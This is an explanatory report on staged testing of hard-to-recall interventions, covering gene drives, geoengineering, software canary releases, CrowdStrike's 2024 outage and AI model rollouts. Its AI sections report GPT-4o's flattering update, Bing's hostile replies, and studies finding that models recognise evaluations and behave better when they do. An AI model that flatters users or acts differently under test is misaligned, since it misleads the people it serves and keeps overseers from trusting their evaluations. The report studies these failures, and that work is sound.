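Real drives sometimes fail to copy themselves, and they may harm their carriers. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) allow for both in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*. Let P be the chance that a cut leads to a successful copy, and f the ratio of a carrier's offspring to a wild animal's. While the drive is rare, nearly every carrier has one copy and passes it to (1 + P)/2 of its offspring instead of half. The number of copies therefore multiplies by f(1 + P) each generation, and the drive tends to spread if this is above 1. Laboratories had reported values of P from 0.37 to 0.99. Even at 0.37, a drive could spread while its carriers left a quarter fewer offspring than wild animals.

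A failed copy can leave a mutation that CRISPR no longer recognises, which makes the chromosome resistant to the drive. Noble and colleagues simulated a population of 500 in which copying worked half the time and carriers lost 10% of their offspring. Releasing ten animals was nearly always enough for the drive to become common before resistance pushed it back, although some biologists had suggested that resistance would stop a drive from invading wild populations and might even make experiments safe. The drive's average peak stayed below 10% only when more than half of the population was resistant beforehand. Mosquitoes lay many eggs, so chance plays a larger part in the fate of each one. About seven mosquitoes therefore count as one animal in this model, which makes the equivalent release only about 70 mosquitoes.

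Another simulation involved five separate populations of 100 animals, with 15 carriers released into one of them. When about one animal migrated every two generations, the drive was virtually certain to reach another population. These results apply only to alteration drives, because a suppression drive might wipe out its local carriers before any of them left.

Kevin Esvelt, one of the biologists behind that study, had helped to propose CRISPR gene drives in 2014 and listed conservation among their uses. In *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, Esvelt and Gemmell (2017) called that suggestion a mistake. New Zealand wanted to eliminate rats, possums and stoats by 2050, but rats carrying a suppression drive might survive there for several years before dying out. In that time, a few could stow away on ships, or people could move them deliberately, since rats cost the United States an estimated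 $19 billion a year. Rabbits had cost New Zealand at most $50 million a year, and that was enough to motivate someone to smuggle in a means of killing them.

Esvelt and Gemmell concluded that a safe field trial of such a drive was probably "an oxymoron". They would build one only against something as bad as malaria, and only if all the affected countries had a realistic path to agreement. They admitted that they might be wrong about the consequences, since Eurasia might do quite well without black and brown rats. But a country that relied on this would risk its neighbours' ecosystems as well as its own.

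### Drives that should stay local

Other biologists have tried to design gene drives that would not spread beyond a small trial. One method is to give the drive a threshold, so that it dies out if it starts in less than a certain share of the population. Dhole, Vella and colleagues (2018), in *Invasion and migration of spatially self‐limiting gene drives*, modelled a design called underdominance, in which the released insects carry two different altered versions of a chromosome. Each version makes a poison and also switches off the other's poison. Insects with both versions survive, as do wild insects with neither, but those with only one of the two versions die.

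Suppose altered chromosomes make up a share p of the total, split equally between the two versions. Then p²/2 of the offspring receive one of each version and live, and (1 − p)² receive neither and live. If p is 60%, 18% of the offspring survive with altered chromosomes and 16% survive without them, so the altered share falls to 53%, and a generation later to 39%. If p is 70%, the altered share rises to 73%. The share grows only if it starts above two-thirds, so testers must release more than two altered insects for every wild one. If a few altered insects wander into the next valley, their share there is far below two-thirds, so the altered chromosomes disappear. The testers could also reverse the trial by releasing enough wild insects to bring the altered share below two-thirds.

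The drawback is that many insects are needed. A *daisy-chain drive* needs far fewer. It has three parts, in which C copies B, and B copies A, which carries the useful gene. Nothing copies C, so it gradually disappears, and then B and A stop spreading. Esvelt and Gemmell thought this might let conservationists start small. But when Dhole and colleagues modelled a daisy-chain drive whose useful gene reduced its carriers' fitness by up to 30%, it almost always spread to the neighbouring population, even if only 0.5% of the insects migrated in each generation. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority, describes these drives as theoretical and lists them among the non-localised kinds.

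In *Modelling daisy quorum drive* (2024), De Haas, Kläy and colleagues studied a gene drive that starts as a daisy chain and later acquires a high threshold. This design might allow a small release without unlimited spread, but so far it exists only as a model.

### The World Health Organization's phases

The World Health Organization recommends four phases for modified mosquitoes in its *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes*:

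| Phase | Where | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory and indoor cages | Does the modification work, and is it safe enough to test outdoors? |
| 2 | Large outdoor cages or isolated sites | Does it work the same way in more natural conditions? |
| 3 | A series of open releases | Does it reduce infection or disease in people? |
| 4 | Public health use | Does it stay safe and effective? |

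Developers should set criteria for continuing or stopping before each new phase, and independent experts should review safety throughout. This phased approach suits *self-limiting* mosquitoes, whose modification fades from the wild population unless people keep releasing more. For a drive that spreads and persists, the organisation expects a series of expanding releases after phase 1. Before the first of these releases, developers should have a well-reasoned case that the mosquitoes will do no more harm to human health than wild ones, and no more harm to the ecosystem than conventional mosquito control.

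*Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* (2024), by Connolly, Burt and other leading developers, describes how such trials might look. The developers hoped to begin within five years. They would first measure whether the drive becomes more common and spreads, which needs no comparison villages because any drive found in wild mosquitoes must have come from the release. To show that it reduces malaria, they would prefer to assign groups of villages at random to release or comparison, although a successful drive will eventually reach the comparison villages too.

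Under this plan, testers can still take the measurements of a staged trial, but they lose most of the control. They can postpone the second release, but the mosquitoes from the first will continue to breed. Connolly and colleagues compare this to biological control, in which governments release a natural enemy of a pest and must also assess most of the risks beforehand.

### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

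Target Malaria, a research project funded partly by the Gates Foundation, tried to work up to a gene drive by testing safer modified mosquitoes first. On 1 July 2019 it released genetically modified sterile males in Bana, a village in western Burkina Faso. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* describes this as the first such release in Africa. Sterile males leave no descendants, and male mosquitoes do not bite, so the effects of a mistake would have disappeared within weeks.

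The second version was a fertile "male bias" mosquito, which has mostly sons. It had no gene drive, so its modification should also die out, but only after several generations. Target Malaria (2025) reports that the country's biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release that July, as did an ethics committee and the villages concerned. On 11 August the team released males at Souroukoudingan. *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025), from ISAAA's biotechnology newsletter, gives the number as 16,000.

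A week later the authorities told the team to suspend all its work. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project nationwide. It said it had sealed the buildings containing modified mosquitoes and would destroy the remaining samples (APA News, *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*, 2025). A local coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) describes a disinformation campaign against the project. *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (AFP, 2025) describes the halt as one of several moves by the military government against outside organisations.

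No one reported that the mosquitoes had hurt anybody, so the halt is weak evidence about their safety and better evidence about consent. The project had every permit it needed but lost its official support within eleven days of the release. Because these mosquitoes had no gene drive, the government could still end the experiment by forbidding more releases. An unlimited drive would have kept spreading even if officials had sealed the laboratory, probably into neighbouring countries too.

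By late 2026 there was no public sign that Burkina Faso had let the project resume, but work continued elsewhere. *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that researchers at a June conference in Tanzania called gene drive mosquitoes a promising tool for eliminating malaria. *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*, a notice from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, describes a study meant to inform larger ones. In November, *Malaria control* (2026), an explainer on SciDev.Net, still described gene-drive research as "nearing Africa".

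### Can anyone test geoengineering?

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Most proposals involve putting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms a haze of tiny droplets. The haze does not multiply, and it falls out of the air within a year or two. But a small amount has no detectable effect on the climate.

In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody could test the use of stratospheric sulphur to cool the planet without nearly full deployment. One reason was that an aircraft can spray sulphur into clean air and measure the first droplets, but a real programme would keep spraying into existing haze. The old droplets would probably grow, and larger droplets reflect less sunlight for the same amount of sulphur. Measuring this effect would require a large, lasting haze.

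Their other reason was that ordinary variation in the weather can hide the effect of a small test. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C. Two eruptions in 2008 and 2009, which put up 1.5 and about 2 million tonnes, had no effect that anyone could distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose the average global temperature varies by about 0.1 °C from year to year, and a test cools the planet by 0.05 °C. To make that difference twice its statistical error, scientists would have to compare 32 years of cooling with 32 years without it. With double the dose, and so a cooling of 0.1 °C, they would need a quarter of the time, or eight years of each.

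A test of solar geoengineering strong enough to give a quick answer could also do serious harm. In climate models, adding 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year to the stratosphere reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than two billion people. If a harvest failed, it would be hard to show whether the test was to blame. Stopping suddenly would also be dangerous, because the warming that the sulfate haze had masked would return within a few years. A stopping rule would therefore have to reduce the dose slowly, while the suspected harm continued.

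MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, thought this too pessimistic. Experiments far too small to affect the climate could still settle some physical questions, such as how droplets form and stick together. To measure the climate's response, they proposed switching a weak haze on and off, so that its effect would stand out against gradual warming. In their simulations, ten years of testing at about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide could rule out a response more than 1.5 °C larger than expected. That is a loose limit, since the expected response was only about 2.2 °C. An estimate accurate to within 25% would take several decades, even with a much stronger test.

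A short test could also mislead, because land cools faster than the sea, which disturbs the monsoon. In the simulations, rainfall in India changed about six times as much per degree of cooling when the haze came and went on a two-year cycle as on a 64-year cycle. No short test could detect slow changes in the ocean.

So the two groups disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Robock and his colleagues accepted that people could test spraying equipment on a small scale, and MacMynowski and colleagues acknowledged that their climate test would be a partial deployment. Like dose escalation in a drug trial, the test could begin with a low dose, but it would expose everyone on Earth from the start.

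The small physical experiments have also met opposition. Harvard researchers planned to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and environmental groups objected to a flight that would only have tested the equipment, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it. Harvard ended the project in 2024. That spring, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. The city stopped them within weeks, although its consultants found no significant risk to health. In 2025 a British government research agency announced funding for several more small outdoor experiments, subject to environmental assessment and local consultation.

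A kilogram of dust could not have harmed anyone in Sweden. The opponents mostly feared what would follow if the experiments succeeded. Promising to review the results before each step does not reassure people who expect every review to end in approval. Robock and his colleagues gave some support to that expectation when they warned that the companies and workers involved in a large test would lobby to continue it.

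### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists in the American bomb programme considered whether the explosion might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Testing a smaller bomb could not rule this out, because a hotter one might still ignite the air, and if the smaller bomb ignited it, the test itself would kill everyone.

Manhattan Project physicists had to rely on calculation to judge whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The reaction could spread only if the nitrogen released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation, and they found that the losses were always greater. Where they lacked measurements, they chose values that favoured ignition, which was sensible because nobody could have corrected a mistake. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in 1946. They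 still recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

A calculation can also leave something out. In 1954 scientists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and their Castle Bravo bomb released about two and a half times the energy they had predicted. Its fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

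### Substitutes for a small trial

If a small trial is impossible or uninformative, testers can still study parts of the problem in other ways:

| Substitute | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and computer models | Whether a known process could spread or run out of control | Any process that the modellers left out |
| Cages | Whether a drive copies itself and how it affects its carriers | Rare mutations, predators, long flights |
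| Islands | How the animals behave in a real ecosystem | Effects on species that live only elsewhere |
| Self-limiting versions | How released animals live and mate, and side effects of the added genes | How an unlimited drive spreads and evolves |
| Volcanoes and ship tracks | How the real atmosphere responds to particles | The effects of decades of steady spraying |

Researchers first tested in cages whether a gene could spread this way in malaria mosquitoes. *Heritable strategies for controlling insect vectors of disease* describes an early experiment in which a self-copying gene from yeast spread through small caged populations over several generations. But if resistance arises once in a million copyings, a cage experiment with 10,000 copyings has about a 1% chance of producing it. Among 100 million wild mosquitoes, it would arise about 100 times per generation, and if the drive reduces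 fertility, the resistant insects will multiply.

A self-limiting version is the safest way to put modified animals outdoors, because the testers can stop, but it is a different product from one designed to spread. If a trial of Target Malaria's sterile males went well, testers could learn something about how laboratory-bred males survive in a village, but nothing about a gene that is still spreading after fifty generations.

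*Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs* (Robock, MacMartin and colleagues, 2013) suggests learning from volcanoes and from ship tracks, the bright lines of cloud that form behind ships. This adds no exposure, since the particles are already in the air. But a volcanic eruption is one large pulse, so it has the same weakness as a short test and probably leads to overestimates of the loss of rain.

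For a hazard that spreads by itself, an island is the most realistic substitute for a small trial, but also the most likely to turn into a full release. The rabbit virus left Wardang Island about a week after it escaped its pens. For an unlimited gene drive, it would be safer to treat the first island release as the final decision, and go ahead only if spread to the whole species would be acceptable. Every country where the species lives would then have to agree before anyone had seen the drive work outdoors. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* reasonably argues that governments need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks, but for an unlimited drive some of that evidence can come only from the release they are deciding on. Waiting for more certainty also does harm, since malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them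 young children in Africa.

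## Gradual release of software and AI models, 2000s–2026

A company that runs software on its own servers can usually withdraw a faulty version within minutes, whereas nobody can recall a released virus or gene drive. The company can also try a new version on one user in a hundred and still have thousands of people in the first stage. Staged testing is therefore cheaper and quicker for software than for almost anything else, and large internet companies do it many times a day.

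### One per cent first

When companies sold programs on disks, they sent an early "beta" version to volunteers and then shipped the finished product to everyone. Web services let engineers give different visitors different versions on the same day. Google opened Gmail by invitation only in 2004, and by the 2010s large companies were releasing many changes gradually, including ones too small for users to notice.

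Software companies have good reason to release changes gradually, because failures often follow a recent change. Google reports that new software or new settings trigger most of its incidents. In October 2021 a routine change to Meta's network made all the company's services unreachable for six hours, as KL, Korenkov and colleagues describe in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026). The navigation company Waze estimates that gradual releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*.

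Google and Netflix share a tool called Kayenta for comparing a program's new version with the old one. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that engineers send about 1% of the traffic to a few machines running the new version, called the canary. They also start the same number of fresh machines with the old version and compare the two groups. Comparing the canary with machines that have been running for weeks would be less fair, because a program often runs more slowly just after it starts.

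A canary that receives 1% of requests can reveal a rare fault if the service is busy enough. Suppose the new version fails on one request in 10,000. If the service handles 10 million requests an hour, the canary receives 100,000 of them and fails on about ten. If the service handles only 10,000 an hour, the canary receives 100, and there is a 99% chance that engineers will see no failures in that hour.

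If the canary does well, the company widens the release. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system at Uber and give this example, in which each stage lasts one day:

| Day | Users with the new feature | Comparison group | Users outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
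| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | None | 0% |

The step ratio falls from five at the first increase to two at the last. A fixed timetable like this one is the simplest method, but if each stage lasts one day, a fault that takes two days to appear will have reached 20% of users by the time its first signs appear. The system can instead wait until it has enough data to detect a fault of a chosen size, or estimate the risk as results arrive and move faster when they look good.

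### How the software decides

*How canary judgment works*, part of the manual for Spinnaker, the release system that uses Kayenta, identifies the statistical test as the Mann–Whitney U test. This test compares every measurement from the canary with every measurement from the fresh copy of the old version and counts how often the canary's is higher.

Suppose the engineers record the response time once a minute for an hour on each version. That gives 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs. If the two versions are equally fast, the canary will be slower in about 1,800 of them. By chance, the count would fall above about 2,240 or below about 1,360 only 2% of the time, so a count outside that range is significant at the tool's 98% level. The test uses only the order of the measurements, so one unusually long delay has little effect on the result.

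The tool also requires the difference to be clearly above zero before counting it. If the canary seems to be 40 milliseconds slower, the whole 98% confidence interval has to lie above 10 milliseconds, a quarter of the estimate. In one of Spinnaker's examples, a version that is 23% slower passes although the engineers had set a limit of 20%, because the measurements varied too much to be conclusive. The tool therefore passes new versions when the results are uncertain, whereas a cautious engineer would run the canary for longer.

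Each measurement passes or fails, and the tool combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. It continues the release if the score is high, restores the old version if it is low, and can refer the decision to a person if it falls in between. Engineers can also mark a measurement as critical, so that a serious failure on it sets the score to zero. A combined score makes false alarms less disruptive, which matters because a healthy version that faces a dozen independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, will set off at least one about 11% of the time.

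Uber and Netflix check their results continuously, using forms of the sequential testing that Abraham Wald developed, so they can stop a bad release in the middle of a stage. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes Netflix's method, which compares the whole distribution of values instead of only the average, and so can catch a version that is faster for most users but much slower for a few. At Uber, Zhao and colleagues found that they had to allow for people who open the app repeatedly. Ten crashes on one phone are weaker evidence of a bad release than ten crashes on ten phones, and a test that treated them alike raised too many false alarms.

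### False alarms, missed warnings and bad retreats

Meta runs automatic checks on every change to its code and settings, but KL and colleagues found that the checks' main drawback was false alarms. Each false alarm delayed a release and those queued behind it, and engineers who saw too many stopped investigating. The company built a tool that replays 30 days of past data to show engineers which real faults a new check would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. Over a year, this tool and other changes cut the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Most teams had never altered the standard checks they started with, so improving those helped more than helping individual teams write better ones.

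Early testing can also reveal a serious problem that the developer then overlooks. In October 2018 a Windows update deleted some users' files. A few volunteers who received the update early had reported this, but Microsoft missed their reports among many others. After the general release, about one installation in 10,000 led to a report of lost files, and the company stopped the update within days. It then let volunteers rate the severity of the problems they reported, so that rare but serious ones would not be mistaken for minor ones.

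Restoring the old version is not always safe either. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new software on seven of its eight servers but overlooked the eighth, where old code began sending unwanted orders. Engineers then removed the new software from the other seven, and those servers began sending unwanted orders too. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

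### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company released new versions of the program to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it skipped these stages for small files that added new attack patterns for the program to look for. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the company classed these files as configuration data, not code.

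At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that caused its security program to look for a 21st piece of information when the program supplied only 20. The program read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and other essential services.

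The company had tested the new capability, and four earlier files of the same kind had worked since March. But the tests and the earlier files had all accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program had never needed to read it. The software that checked each file before release was written on the mistaken assumption that the program would supply 21 items. The file that did the damage was the first to require the program to read the 21st item. Like the polio vaccine from Cutter's factory, it differed in an important way from what had been tested.

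This was an ideal fault for a small first stage to catch, because it was common and appeared almost at once. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of the same computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Somebody would still have had to notice the crashes, and a crashed computer cannot send an error report, so a release system has to treat missing reports as a bad sign. Spinnaker, for example, fails a new version automatically if at least half of the measurements are missing.

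Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Many crashed again before they could download the correction, and staff had to restart each one and delete the file by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July.

CrowdStrike had a reason to release updates quickly, since attackers may use a new method within hours and customers have no protection against it until they get the update. But testing the update on 1% of machines for an hour would have delayed the other 99% by only an hour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) acknowledges that every such file should be released in stages. Each one now goes to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups, with a wait after each increase, and customers can choose where and when to install it.

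CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reported that the program can now detect repeated crashes and switch the computer to a safe mode without human help, which addresses the slowest part of the 2024 recovery. Customers can also schedule later updates for their most important machines or stay on a particular version of the files. Waiting protects those customers, but someone still has to update early, and a company's spare test machines may not reveal a fault that appears only on a busy hospital server.

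### GPT-2: four releases in nine months

In February 2019 the research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued any text the user gave it. AI developers usually published their models in full, but OpenAI at first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the largest to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released the larger versions in steps, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) presents as a way to gain time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

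| Release in 2019 | Parameters | How credible readers found its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI released increasingly strong versions of the model, and anyone in the world could download each one on the day it came out. A software rollout, by contrast, starts with a small group of users. OpenAI's approach was roughly like raising the dose in a drug trial, except that only a few people in a trial take each dose.

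Between releases, OpenAI and four outside research groups looked for problems. In one Cornell University experiment, 72% of readers judged articles from GPT-2 to be credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for their cause. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. It also said it was more willing to release the fourth model because readers found its output only slightly more credible than the third's.

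OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. If the model wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, it would flag 95 articles by the model and 495 by people. More than four in five of the flagged articles would be human-written.

Critics doubted that the delay protected anyone. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some of them also held back their largest versions, which the company took as a sign that developers could coordinate. But *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), citing a student who had reportedly reproduced GPT-2, called this kind of self-regulation "rather limited".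 Later in August two students at Brown University trained and published a full-size model, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*, and OpenAI could then achieve little by withholding its own.

The EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a list of general dangers without a rigorous risk assessment, and that secrecy kept independent researchers from studying those dangers or finding remedies. On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* questioned the widespread assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

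The absence of reported misuse was weak evidence, because propagandists have no reason to disclose their tools. OpenAI said that misuse of the August model could change its plans, so the November release was at least potentially conditional, but it did not say how much misuse would stop the release. Still, the staged release had few drawbacks, gave researchers several months to work on detection, and set a precedent when the stakes were low. Jack Clark, who had worked on OpenAI's policy at the time, looked back on the episode five years later. According to Willison (2024), Clark still wanted governments to monitor the spread and abilities of AI more systematically, but had become very cautious about giving them powers that they would never hand back.

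### The public as the test group

OpenAI did not release the weights of its next large model, GPT-3. From June 2020, selected customers could send text to the model on the company's servers, which let OpenAI watch for misuse and cut off abusers. It later turned this into a general policy, often called iterative deployment. The company releases a model, learns from how people use it, improves the safeguards and then releases a stronger one. OpenAI argued that nobody can foresee every use in a laboratory, and that society adapts more easily to a series of improvements than to one sudden jump.

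Experience gave the policy some support. OpenAI had worried that people would use GPT-3 for political disinformation, but in 2022 it reported that it had more often found problems such as advertising spam for dubious medical products. In February 2023, early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it could become hostile or declare its love for them in long conversations. Microsoft had not expected such long conversations, and limited them to five questions while it worked on the problem.

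Critics object that the public then becomes the test group without having agreed to it, as sociologists had earlier complained about society being used as a laboratory. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users within about two months. Demand determined how many people joined at each stage, and nobody reviewed the results before the next million joined. Users had accepted the terms of service, which is much less than informed consent. Other people were affected without having agreed to anything, including teachers whose pupils handed in machine-written essays and people who received more convincing scam messages.

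A developer can release weaker models before stronger ones and still try each model on a small share of users first. The company could reply that developing models in secret would only lead to a larger shock later. That is a good reason to release weaker models first, but not a reason to give each model to everybody in its first week.

### GPT-4o: the users liked it

By 2025 OpenAI was running such small tests, and one of them gave a misleading result. On 24 and 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had by default. The new version flattered people. In conversations that users posted online, it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. On 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

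OpenAI explained the failure the following week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had passed its automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, so the company had to choose between the experts' impressions and the favourable figures. It went with the figures, which it later called the wrong decision. It also thought the update had gone wrong partly because the training had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

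Staged testing works only if someone looks for the harm and acts on it (the fifth condition at the start of this report), and that condition was not met here. The small trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery, so the flattery looked like an improvement. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI could at least withdraw the model, because it ran on the company's own servers. Afterwards the company promised to measure flattery before each release, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to stop a release over bad behaviour even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. The last change matters most, because someone had noticed the fault in time and the company had released the model anyway.

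Ordinary software release tools count crashes and delays, so they do not detect terrible advice that a model gives promptly and without a software error. Models that learn from changing data add another difficulty, which *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) says has received little formal study. If a bank retrains its fraud detector after criminals change their methods, fraud patterns may change again during the trial, and the new version may have learned from mislabelled cases, so a one-week comparison can favour the wrong model.

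### Inside users, outside testers and restricted access

Developers of the most capable models now usually have their own staff test them first, followed by outside testers. According to OpenAI's documents, the company spent about six months on safety work after training GPT-4, and more than 50 outside experts tried to make the model do harm in their own fields. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, giving paying subscribers access before other users.

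In April 2026 Anthropic, another American developer, released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. About a dozen large firms and foundations, including CrowdStrike, joined the programme, called Project Glasswing, at the start, along with some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Before its own staff could use an early version widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, which it said it had not done before. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

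On 9 November 2026 the company released one model in two versions, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The public version relies on its safeguards to contain the hazard, so anyone who gets around them has access to much the same abilities as an approved organisation.

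Restricted access can serve two aims, which call for different early users and different conditions for wider release. If the developer wants to find faults in the model, it needs users who resemble the eventual public, and it can widen the release when enough of them have used the model without trouble. If the aim is to give defenders time, the developer needs people who can repair vulnerable software, whether or not they resemble the public. Wider release should then depend on how many repairs people have installed, because the model may work perfectly while other software is still vulnerable.

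Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access repair 100 a month. If criminals get an equally capable model after six months, 400 flaws are still open. The developer can reduce that number by giving more defenders early access, but this makes it more likely that somebody will leak that access. The developer also cannot control when a competitor will release a similar model, as OpenAI learned when others copied GPT-2.

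### What these stages miss

Trusted users reveal very little about misuse. Suppose one member of the public in 10,000 would use a model to commit a crime. A million users would include about 100 such people, but 1,000 carefully chosen security engineers would probably include none. A year without an incident in that group would be almost no evidence of what would happen after a general release, and doubling the group would not help. Developers therefore pay testers to behave like criminals, but the testers can only try what they think of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

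Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them, so they have to find serious faults before publication. A company that keeps the weights can restore an earlier version for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but people who have downloaded a model can copy it, remove its safeguards and keep using it indefinitely. A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA language model in February 2023, and copies were circulating publicly about a week later.

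A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect the conditions of an official emissions test and reduce their pollution until it was over, which regulators exposed in 2015. A language model can learn to recognise tests from its training text, without anyone programming it to. In a 2025 study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

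A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem only if the model then behaves better than it otherwise would. Anthropic found some sign of this in September 2025, when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and when researchers suppressed its internal representation of that idea, it misbehaved somewhat more often. Gradual release partly addresses the problem, because conversations with real users lack the usual signs of a test. But it relies on exposing those users to faults that testing before release was supposed to catch.

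### The EU rules on testing AI in use

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates trials on real people before an AI system goes on sale. The rules cover uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who receives a welfare benefit. A developer can run the trial in a "regulatory sandbox", a programme supervised by a national authority. Outside a sandbox, the developer must send the authority a plan and obtain approval, though in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days.

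The trial may last up to six months, with one extension of the same length. Participants must normally give informed consent and can leave at any time without giving a reason. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. It must also report any serious incident and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the trial. These conditions resemble the rules for drug trials more than ordinary software practice. But the plan only has to state how many people the trial will involve and where. The Act does not require the developer to start with a small group or schedule a review before adding people.

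The rules on trials have applied since 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and Council agreed to postpone most of the duties on high-risk systems themselves, until December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use and August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. They also gave national governments until August 2027 to open their sandboxes. Until December 2027, therefore, a developer needs permission to test a recruitment system on a few hundred applicants but does not have to meet the full requirements for selling it.

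General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT fall under separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must report serious incidents, but they do not have to release them gradually. An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so a small trial like the one OpenAI ran before its GPT-4o update would probably not need an authority's approval or the special consent that the Act requires for high-risk trials.
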